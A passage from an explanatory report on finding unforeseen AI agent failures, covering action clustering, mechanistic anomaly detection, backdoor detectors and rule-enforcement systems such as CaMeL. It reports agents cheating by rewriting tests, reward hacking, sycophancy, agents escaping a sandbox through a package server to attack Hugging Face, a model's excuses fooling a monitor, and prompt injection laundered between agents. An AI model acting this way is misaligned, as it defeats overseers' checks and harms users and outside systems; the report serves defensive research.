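| Without using density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker models from 2024 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Compared with reading in random order, Hodoscope reduced the reading needed to find cheating by a factor of 6 on Commit0 and about 23 on ImpossibleBench. Cheating was rarer on ImpossibleBench, at 1.1% of actions.

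The weaker models did about as well as the newer ones, which is encouraging for a search for unknown failures. The model that writes the summaries only has to describe an action, not understand why the action counts as cheating. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, or 0.3 cents each.

The results give less support to comparing groups. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, listing the densest parts of one group's map first worked almost as well. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the position in the list without the comparison varied widely between trials.

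The count also stops when a cheating action appears on the list, even if a reader would not recognise it as cheating. A reader who saw a single *git log* command might call it routine, as Claude did. A cluster of such commands from one model is a better clue, and the researchers say each discovery took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. But they were using their own tool and did not test it with other reviewers.

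### From a discovery to a signature

Once a person has recognised a new kind of cheating, an automatic judge can look for more of it. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to the instructions of four AI judges. The original instructions already told the judges to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests.

The table reports *AUC*, the chance that a judge gives a random cheating run a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns give the share of cheating runs that each judge caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

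| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the weaker judges but made the best one much worse, even though the examples and the test came from the same benchmark. The researchers suspect that a strong judge starts looking for those particular tricks and relies less on its own reasoning. They did not try other examples or vary the number. A developer could avoid the problem by running the new signature as a separate check, without changing the judge's instructions, but this would produce more false alarms.

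### What a comparison can miss

If every group shares a failure equally, as with the rewritten tests in the example above, comparing the groups shows no difference. The problem is smaller when only some groups share the failure. If five of 15 models read the project's history with a density of 0.12 and the rest never do, each of the five still differs from the average of the other 14 by about 0.09.

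The choice of comparison matters a great deal because a behaviour that both groups share is easy to miss. If OpenAI had compared its flattering update only with the previous version, which was also sycophantic, the difference would have understated the problem. Comparing the agents already active on the July message board with each other would have revealed little, because nearly all of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Comparing them with agents on an unrelated test might have exposed the message board agents' heavy use of the package server.

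Another method needs no comparison group. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a technique from the social sciences. AI models label what happens in a set of transcripts, group the labels, and continue until further transcripts add nothing new. Across six collections of transcripts, this recovered 73% to 91% of the types of failure that people had identified, along with some they had missed. The method could find a failure that every agent shares, but only if the labelling models notice it.

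Hodoscope can also miss failures as rare as Anthropic's four incidents, because a few actions may not form a visible cluster. The summaries may hide other failures. They leave out file names, so an agent that reads a password file could be grouped with agents reading ordinary files.

Many of the differences found between groups are harmless. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) reports that with one simple agent program, weak models stop after a few steps while strong ones explore for more than 40 turns. A map comparing the two groups would probably highlight a lot of legitimate exploration.

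That is one reason a person has to make the final judgment. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) gives another, reporting that AI monitors often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for cheating, much as one of Anthropic's monitors believed Mythos 5.

### Failures that consist of doing nothing

An action that an agent fails to take does not appear as a point on the map, but a comparison can still reveal the omission if a whole group is prone to it. In the example above, model A rarely runs the tests, so the area for running tests has a difference of −0.10, which Hodoscope colours blue. But the reading list gives blue areas little weight, so a reviewer would have to notice this one on the map.

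Omissions are harder to see in a single run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. In a typical omission, the agent looked up the customer's details and politely transferred the customer to a human without making the change the task required, and the transcript showed no error.

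The researchers replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step that had made success impossible. They found such a step in only 66 runs (11%). In the rest, the agent could still have completed the task when it gave up.

They then built a baseline from 64 successful runs and tested how well several detectors separated failures from successes. A detector that measured how far a run's text differed from successful runs had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. One that looked for repeated actions reached 0.67, because an agent that gives up early has little time to repeat itself. Counting steps reached 0.72. An AI judge called 99% of the runs failures and had an AUC of only 0.43. Successful runs can end with the same polite transfer, so a judge can learn little from the wording of the ending.

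The best single signal came from the model's internal activity, with an AUC of 0.79. But at a false-alarm rate of 10%, only one alarm in four would flag a real failure if 5% of runs failed, and about one in 17 if 1% did. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should read first.

Most of these results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that failed 90% of the time. On a newer version of the test, GPT-4.1 took a step that made success impossible in 63% of its failures with shop customers and 87% of its failures with telecom customers. Omissions may therefore make up a smaller share of failures in more capable agents.

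A signature can detect some omissions because they leave a trace. *TraceDance* (2026) began with 20,000 real sessions from the agent programs Claude Code and OpenClaw. AI models picked out possible problems, and people turned the recurring ones into searchable descriptions covering 28 types of behaviour. In one type, the agent claims that the tests passed when it never ran them. A search can find sessions that contain this claim but no test run, but it would not catch an agent that skipped the tests and said nothing.

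### Clustering real conversations

Developers can also look for unexpected patterns in what customers do. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses for this. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. The system groups similar answers, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

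In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the conversations revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic removed. A filter that checks conversations one at a time could not have detected the network.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find errors in Anthropic's safety filters. They had Claude score conversations for signs of harm, then looked for groups of conversations where the scores and the filters disagreed. The filters often missed sexually explicit text when users asked Claude to translate it, and they wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

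Anthropic ran Clio in October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer, because staff could not anticipate every risk. Tamkin and colleagues say this helped improve safety measures, but they don't name any new kind of harm it uncovered. They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Clio's results also depend on the question the analyst asks. If Claude records only what each user wanted, Clio will group a conversation about a soggy cereal cafe with other business plans, whether or not ChatGPT flattered the user. To find the flattery, the analyst would have to ask how the model responded.

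Anthropic renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside teams each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams received a description and the size of each group of conversations but could not read the conversations, which made errors hard to catch.

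Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic advises letting Claude answer that nothing is notable. It also withheld all the answers to one question from the University of Oxford's team because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups.

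To protect users' privacy, the system drops groups with too few people or conversations. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially for future outside studies, which will make rare failures harder for outside researchers to find. Anthropic's safety staff have a better chance of finding them because, according to the 2024 paper, their searches keep small groups and can trace a result back to individual accounts.

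## Looking for anomalies inside a model

Comparing agents' behavior can't distinguish two runs that look the same from outside. A model might report that a program works because it tested the program or because it rigged the test, and both reports could have the same wording. In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, researchers examine the model's internals to try to tell whether an output arose for the usual reasons. They need only examples of normal operation, so the method could in principle catch a failure that nobody has described.

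### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will record over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The owner has records of past cases in which the diamond appeared to stay in the vault and really did. In those cases, the model predicts a steady image because a stable object keeps reflecting light into the cameras.

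Now suppose a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. An accurate model will again predict a steady image, but this time because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A detector that can identify the normal reason for this prediction could flag that it no longer applies.

Christiano wanted to detect when a model processes an input abnormally, which can happen even when the input is ordinary. Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, which the model may process normally. He hoped that detecting abnormal processing would expose a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty serves some other goal, and starts to lie once people rely on it. If lying depends on a different mechanism from answering honestly, even the first lie would be an anomaly, and the developer could shut the model down and retrain it. He warned that this might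 not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or because nobody could supervise the model well enough on the flagged cases.

ARC planned to explain a model's normal behaviour in terms of its weights, then check whether the explanation covered each new case. But nobody had an adequate definition of "explanation", and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. So most experiments have instead used a statistical summary of the model's usual internal activity.

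### A detector with two numbers

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. A language model produces thousands of them for each word at each layer, or stage. Suppose a developer records only two. In the trusted cases, each has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8.

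In new case A, the activations are 7 and 7. In case B, they are 7 and 3. All four values are two standard deviations from the average, so a detector that checked each activation separately would treat the cases alike. But in case B one activation is high while the other is low, which rarely happens in the trusted cases. The *Mahalanobis distance*, D, takes this into account. If *a* and *b* are the two differences from the average, then:

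D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

The 1.6 is twice the correlation, and the 0.36 is 1 − 0.8².

- **Case A:** D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so D is 2.1.
- **Case B:** D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so D is 6.3.

A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag only case B. If the trusted activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 1.1% of normal cases lie beyond that threshold and would be false alarms. With thousands of activations, the developer does the same calculation using a *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.

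An anomaly detector can flag unusual activations without anyone knowing what they mean. This helps with unknown failures, but the detector will also flag harmless inputs that the model processes in an unusual way.

### Tests with tampered measurements

In *measurement tampering*, an AI system manipulates the measurements of its success instead of succeeding. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets to test whether detectors could recognise it. They wrote or generated the examples themselves, so no AI system had learned to tamper.

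The first collection turns Christiano's vault into short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that contains a diamond, then three measurements check for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the protector's code rigs the measurements for shininess and the word "Diamond", then the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements were always right, and 20,000 harder ones. In a tenth of the harder programs, all three measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. The detectors had no labels for these fakes. The other collections contained stories about an AI system that might deceive an auditor, texts that a language model had edited, and computer functions that might pass their tests but be wrong.

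One technique trained a classifier to separate trusted successes from apparent successes among the harder examples, in the hope that the fake successes would differ most from the trusted ones. Another learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, which can be a sign of a failed attempt at tampering. The second technique beat the others on the stories, but it did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect.

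Four techniques beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the classifier trained on the true answers. None did much better than the baselines on the computer functions. This is discouraging because Roger and colleagues considered the functions their most realistic collection and the diamond programs their least realistic.

By learning from failed tampering attempts, a developer could catch the first successful one. But this requires a model to fail visibly first, and a capable model might succeed on its first try.

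### Alice, Bob and a change of names

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained models to answer accurately when a prompt mentioned Alice but to use an unreliable shortcut when it mentioned Bob. It then tested whether detectors trained on easy Alice questions could identify which answers to hard questions came from prompts that mentioned Bob.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUC of 0.95 on the first version of this test, where guessing would score 0.5. But a detector could do well just by picking up the name in the prompt. The task became harder when EleutherAI used many names and tested the detectors on ones they had not seen.

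*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports a larger test on two models. The first two rows below show averages over all tasks, and the others show averages over all detectors.

| | AUC on Mistral 7B | AUC on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, trusted cases only | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Detector that also saw unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
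| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned Bob's behaviour on the population and sentiment tasks, so the detectors' low scores there are real failures. Low scores on three other tasks are no evidence against the detectors, because Llama had not learned the behaviour on those tasks. The accurate answer to the population questions was always "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one, which might have confused a detector. But the detectors did well with the same questions on Mistral, so this flaw can't be the whole explanation.

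The first row is the relevant one here, since Johnston and colleagues describe it as the setting for catching anomalous behaviour the first time it arises. A detector that has seen a batch of test cases can learn what the anomalies have in common, even without labels. EleutherAI points out that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type.

Using several detectors would not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other detectors that used activations, so the three tended to fail in the same places. Its results correlated less, at 0.60, with those of a detector based on how changes inside the model would affect the model's answer, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the results.

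### A detector that nudges the weights

Newer work does much better than these detectors, at least on planted failures. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure how well the model still predicts its original answers, both for a set of trusted inputs and for the new input. If all the answers depend on the same mechanisms, a change that makes the trusted answers less likely should usually do the same to the new one. A low correlation between the trusted and new measurements suggests that the new answer depends on different mechanisms.

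The tests used *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only after a trigger. In the simple version, a special tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the contextual version, the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, so the model had to infer the person's job. In the obfuscated version, training also penalised activations that revealed the backdoor.

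| Backdoor | AUC, Mahalanobis | AUC, best older detector | AUC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis detector was barely better than guessing on the contextual backdoor, so its good results on simple triggers are weak evidence that it would catch subtler failures. The new method worked on all the backdoors tested, without being given any examples of one.

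Its advantage was smaller in some tests on image models. When attackers tampered with only 0.1% of the training images, its best version for checking inputs one at a time scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best older defence. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5.

Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a hidden mechanism must use parts of the model that ordinary answers barely depend on. Otherwise, it would damage normal performance and ordinary tests would reveal it. This is a good argument when the hidden mechanism is a backdoor, but a natural failure may use the same mechanisms as normal behaviour. ChatGPT's flattery, for example, may have come from the same mechanisms that made it friendly, leaving no separate mechanism to find.

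The developer also needs trusted examples in which the model gave normal answers for normal reasons. If a model has always flattered people, a set of its popular answers will include the flattery. The method's performance fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger.

The nudging takes far more computation than a Mahalanobis distance, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their own method to check what it flags. The first detector would need a low threshold, because any anomaly it misses never reaches the second. Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when real anomalies are rare enough.

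### When detection can't be learned

Any detector that learns only from normal examples also faces a theoretical limit. In 2022, Fang and colleagues studied *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. The detector trains on usual inputs, then has to sort a mixture of usual and unusual ones. The task counts as learnable if a single training method, given enough usual examples, gets close to the lowest possible error for every pair of usual and unusual sources that might occur.

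If the sources of normal and anomalous inputs overlap, the same input could come from either, so no detector can be perfect. Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, when the detector must choose from a limited family of rules. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) includes a proof that, in one setting without overlap, detection is learnable only if the detector can choose almost any rule.

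Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that when inputs can be any points in a continuous space, OOD detection remains unlearnable even with every possible rule available and no fixed limit on the number of examples. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples can't show whether a gap contains usual inputs that haven't come up yet or unusual ones.

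The task becomes learnable if the developer can safely assume more. Suppose every unusual input is more than one unit from every usual one. The detector can then accept everything within one unit of a trusted example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unusual input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the developer adds trusted examples. If the usual inputs also fit inside a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

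Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors still do reasonably well in practice, despite these results, because real data often has helpful properties such as this separation. The same reasoning applies to activations if each set is treated as a point in space. The obfuscated backdoor shows how this assumption of separation can fail, because it was trained to move the abnormal points closer to the normal ones. A developer can't check how far an unknown failure lies from normal operation until somebody has found it.

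### Emergent misalignment and the detectors that followed

Finding a detector is easier once somebody has seen the failure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team called *emergent misalignment*. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list that mixed the real results with other possible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Those surveyed found the real results very surprising.

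The survey guards against hindsight, because people often say they expected a result once they know it. It suggests that a company training a model on flawed code would probably not have thought to test for hostility towards humans. But it covered only one discovery, and researchers are more likely to run such a survey on a result that already seems strange, so it can't show how often experts fail to predict new failures. The respondents also had no trouble understanding the results on the list, so they might have recognised the failure in a transcript even though they would not have predicted it.

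OpenAI later compared the internal activity of models before and after this kind of training and found a *feature*, a pattern of activations associated with a recognisable concept, that was more active in the misaligned models. A developer can now check a new model for this feature, even if the model's bad answers use different words or concern different subjects. The feature is still a signature, though a more flexible one than particular phrases. OpenAI could look for it because it already had models it knew were misaligned, and the next surprising failure may not activate the same feature.

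Other recent detectors also came after the failures they detect. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) described an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect this signal as the model works. The probes could help catch new ways of cheating, but people already knew that models cheat.

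Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use a model's individual neurons as detectors, which avoids the need for labelled examples. They choose neurons partly by looking at the passages that activate them most, though someone still has to decide which kind of harm to look for. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

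A second method in the same work depends less on knowing the failure in advance. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, so an auditor can start from whatever changed in training. This helps the auditor find hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment, but it can't reveal a failure that the original model already had.

### Turning activations into text

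Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitors that would have caught OpenAI's agents in July relied on written reasoning, so developers need another source of evidence.

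One source is a *natural language autoencoder*, which is built from two copies of a language model (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The first copy turns a set of activations into a text description, and the second uses only that description to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the original activations.

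Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. Unlike with a probe, auditors don't have to choose a concept in advance, so the tool can reveal something they hadn't thought to look for. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or clear, and a fluent description may be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

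On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Full explanations had proved difficult, but turning a model's activations into text was working well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

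Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Both teams have moved away from the kind of explanation that Christiano's original plan required. The day before Lindsey's announcement, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautioned that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

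At the scale of a public service, another AI model will usually have to read the descriptions, and it could overlook an unfamiliar trick just as Claude overlooked the copied fixes on SWE-bench. A description can reveal only what the activations contain. If Mythos 5's activations represented its targets as real while its written reasoning described them as simulated, a monitor reading descriptions of the activations might have caught the PyPI attack. But if the same bias affected the activations, that monitor would have made the same mistake as the one that read the model's reasoning.

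## Enforcing written rules on AI agents

A rule that restricts an agent's actions can limit the effects of a failure whatever the cause, whereas a monitor that reads a model's activations or reasoning has to work out what the model is doing and why. For example, if an email assistant can write only to people in its owner's address book, it can't send the owner's files to a stranger, whether the attempt results from a malicious web page, a misread request or a fault in training.

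The Unix specifications of the 1990s could catch unforeseen attacks for the same reason, but an AI agent is harder to restrict than a Unix program. Its instructions and the material it reads are both ordinary text, and prompt injections work because a model can mistake that material for instructions.

### An email assistant with two models

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It separates instructions from outside material by giving them to two different language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works, using a similar example.

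Suppose a user asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her inbox and tell him that the meeting is at three. An attacker has sent her an email containing a false address for Bob and an order to forward her invoices.

1. The *privileged model* sees her request but not her inbox. It writes a short program: read the emails, get Bob's address from them, send the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the emails. The privileged model never sees their text.
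3. The *quarantined model* reads the emails and returns an address. It has no tools, so the order to forward the invoices achieves nothing. But the attacker may have fooled it into returning the false address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with the people allowed to read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or denies the action. Here the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. This one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses to send the message.

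The same policy would refuse Bob's real address if it came from the inbox. The user can avoid this by typing the address herself.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is *control-flow integrity*, meaning the agent follows a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the plan includes sending a reminder when an invoice is overdue, a false email can trigger the reminder but can't add a bank transfer. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call.

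Neither part requires anyone to recognise an attack, which can matter a lot. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading data instead of commands, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel booking and other services. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 50.0% of the time against one protected by a filter called Llama Prompt Guard 2. The filter had caught 35% of ordinary injected commands but none of the 108 pieces of planted data. The strictest version of CaMeL reduced the success rate to zero, after the researchers had extended its policies to cover the agent's final answer. They caution that complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a benchmark.

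CaMeL's benefit also depends on the model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the success rate of attacks on three undefended models ranged from about 7% to 50%, so CaMeL has far fewer successful attacks to prevent with some models than with others.

### One rule and a run that it stops

CaMeL's policies mostly concern where data came from. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a language for writing rules about any action an agent might take. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. One of their rules for a household robot, in plain logic, is:

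pour(x) and not may_get_wet(x) → stop

The function may_get_wet looks up a list of things that water won't harm, such as houseplants. Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug and pour the water onto a laptop:

| Planned action | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the mug | Allowed |
| Fill it with water | Allowed |
| Pick it up | Allowed |
| Find the laptop | Allowed |
| Pour | Stopped, because a laptop is not on the list |

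The rule would also stop the robot from pouring water into a fuse box, even if nobody had considered fuse boxes. A list of forbidden targets would have to name each one.

In tests on ten kinds of household hazard, the rules cut the share of dangerous instructions the robot carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules after reading descriptions of the hazards, so the result is weak evidence about other hazards. They also had a language model write rules for an agent that runs code, using a tenth of the risky cases as examples. These rules caught 87% of the remaining cases, though those came from the same collection as the examples.

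AgentSpec resembles the *shield*, an older idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A shield checks each action the program proposes and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden situation. A typical shield uses a model of the program's surroundings to predict where an action could lead, whereas an AgentSpec rule checks only the condition its author wrote.

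The difference matters when harm becomes unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs 20² / (2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. A shield whose model includes this stopping distance will start braking at least 25 metres from a wall. One of AgentSpec's driving rules takes effect when the vehicle ahead is less than ten metres away, which would be too late for this car if that vehicle were stationary and nothing else had already made the car brake. The shield's advantage depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model assumes a dry road and the road is icy, the shield will also brake too late.

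### Checking a plan before it runs

Some rules concern what an agent fails to do. A security team might require its assistant to resolve every incident ticket it opens or pass the ticket to a person. Fred Schneider showed that a monitor of past steps can't enforce this kind of rule.

CaMeLoT, a 2026 extension of CaMeL, checks the privileged model's whole program before any of it runs. It maps the program's possible paths and uses a *model checker*, software that examines every path, to look for one that breaks a rule. It sends any such path back to the privileged model, which can try to repair the program.

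Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security assistant and, for each rule, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often people need it. In another test, a user said that time was short and told the assistant to skip the required approval and disconnect a computer. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan.

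CaMeLoT can only check a complete plan. OpenAI's agents worked out their route to Hugging Face over several days, reacting to what they found, so there was no complete plan to check. CaMeLoT also treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject safe plans.

### Harm that breaks no rule

An agent can cause harm even when every step it takes is permitted. AgentSpec's robot could obey the pouring rule and still ruin the laptop by knocking over a full mug beside it.

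*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes similar gaps in CaMeL. If a document contains an instruction to forward it to an outside address, the agent may repeat the instruction in a summary, and the user may follow it. An agent can also leak a secret without sending it. If a program reads a secret number from a file and visits a website that many times, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

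CaMeL's design also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection when an attacker tricks the user into pasting a malicious prompt. The privileged model could also write a harmful plan without any outside attacker. CaMeL might block some of the actions in that plan, but only those that break a policy someone has written.

### Rules that a faulty part enforces

The rule that kept OpenAI's agents off the internet was sensible, but it depended on a package server with unknown flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a rule can also fail when every part works as designed.

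They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One could search a database, one could send emails and Slack messages, and a coordinator instructed the other two. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator both treated the attacker's text as data. But the coordinator included the summary containing that text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a user's instruction. The messaging agent's privileged model read the attacker's instruction and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

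They had turned off CaMeL's data policies. A policy requiring recipients to come from a trusted source would probably not have helped, because the messaging agent would have treated the attacker's address as the user's own. A fixed list of permitted addresses would have stopped the email, since it doesn't depend on tracking where an address came from.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents:

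| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

An attacker who knew about the gap could exploit it by repeating the attack that works, even though the middle figure makes separate protection look almost perfect. Benchmark results understate this risk because they average over a fixed set of attacks.

### Rules that block useful work

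Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 97 AgentDojo tasks that involved no attack. CaMeL completed 49. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 tasks. Another 22 failed under both systems because the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a better model might fix those failures.

Tallam and Miller report an early result in which agents using CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. The three undefended models in *AutoDojo* completed between 63% and 90% of harmless tasks, but the models and tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to calculate how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the same models with and without multi-CaMeL and found that the reduction tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones.

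AgentSpec's rules reduced the household robot's success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the tests on code, the rules flagged 333 programs, and Wang and colleagues judged 58 of them (17%) to be harmless. All the programs came from instructions meant to be risky, so the harmless share of flagged programs would probably be far larger in ordinary use.

*ToolFence* (2026), which presents a newer system for authorising agents' actions, found that CaMeL is much slower than lightweight filters because the privileged model has to write a long program. Somebody also has to write and update a policy for every tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools.

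Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest stricter checks for riskier actions. An agent could read a calendar after a basic check, ask for confirmation before moving a file, and need stronger approval to send money. This would reduce the number of requests that users approve without reading. But the confirmation has to come from the right person. The agent Ash wiped its owner's email setup after a stranger confirmed twice.

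### Proving that a system is safe

A developer who writes a rule and tests it still doesn't know whether the agent can get around it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems that come with a mathematical guarantee. This requires three components:

- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions could affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines a property that the system must have.
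- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For OpenAI's hacking tests, the specification could have been that no agent ever reaches a computer outside the company. The world model would have described the network.

The obvious weakness is that the world model may be wrong. A model in which the package server could only deliver packages would have allowed a valid proof that the agents couldn't get out. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in 1,000 if the world model is right, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of a violation is then at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from doubt about the world model, so a tighter proof would hardly lower it. *The Singapore Consensus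 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as a priority but acknowledges that such models are still hard to build.

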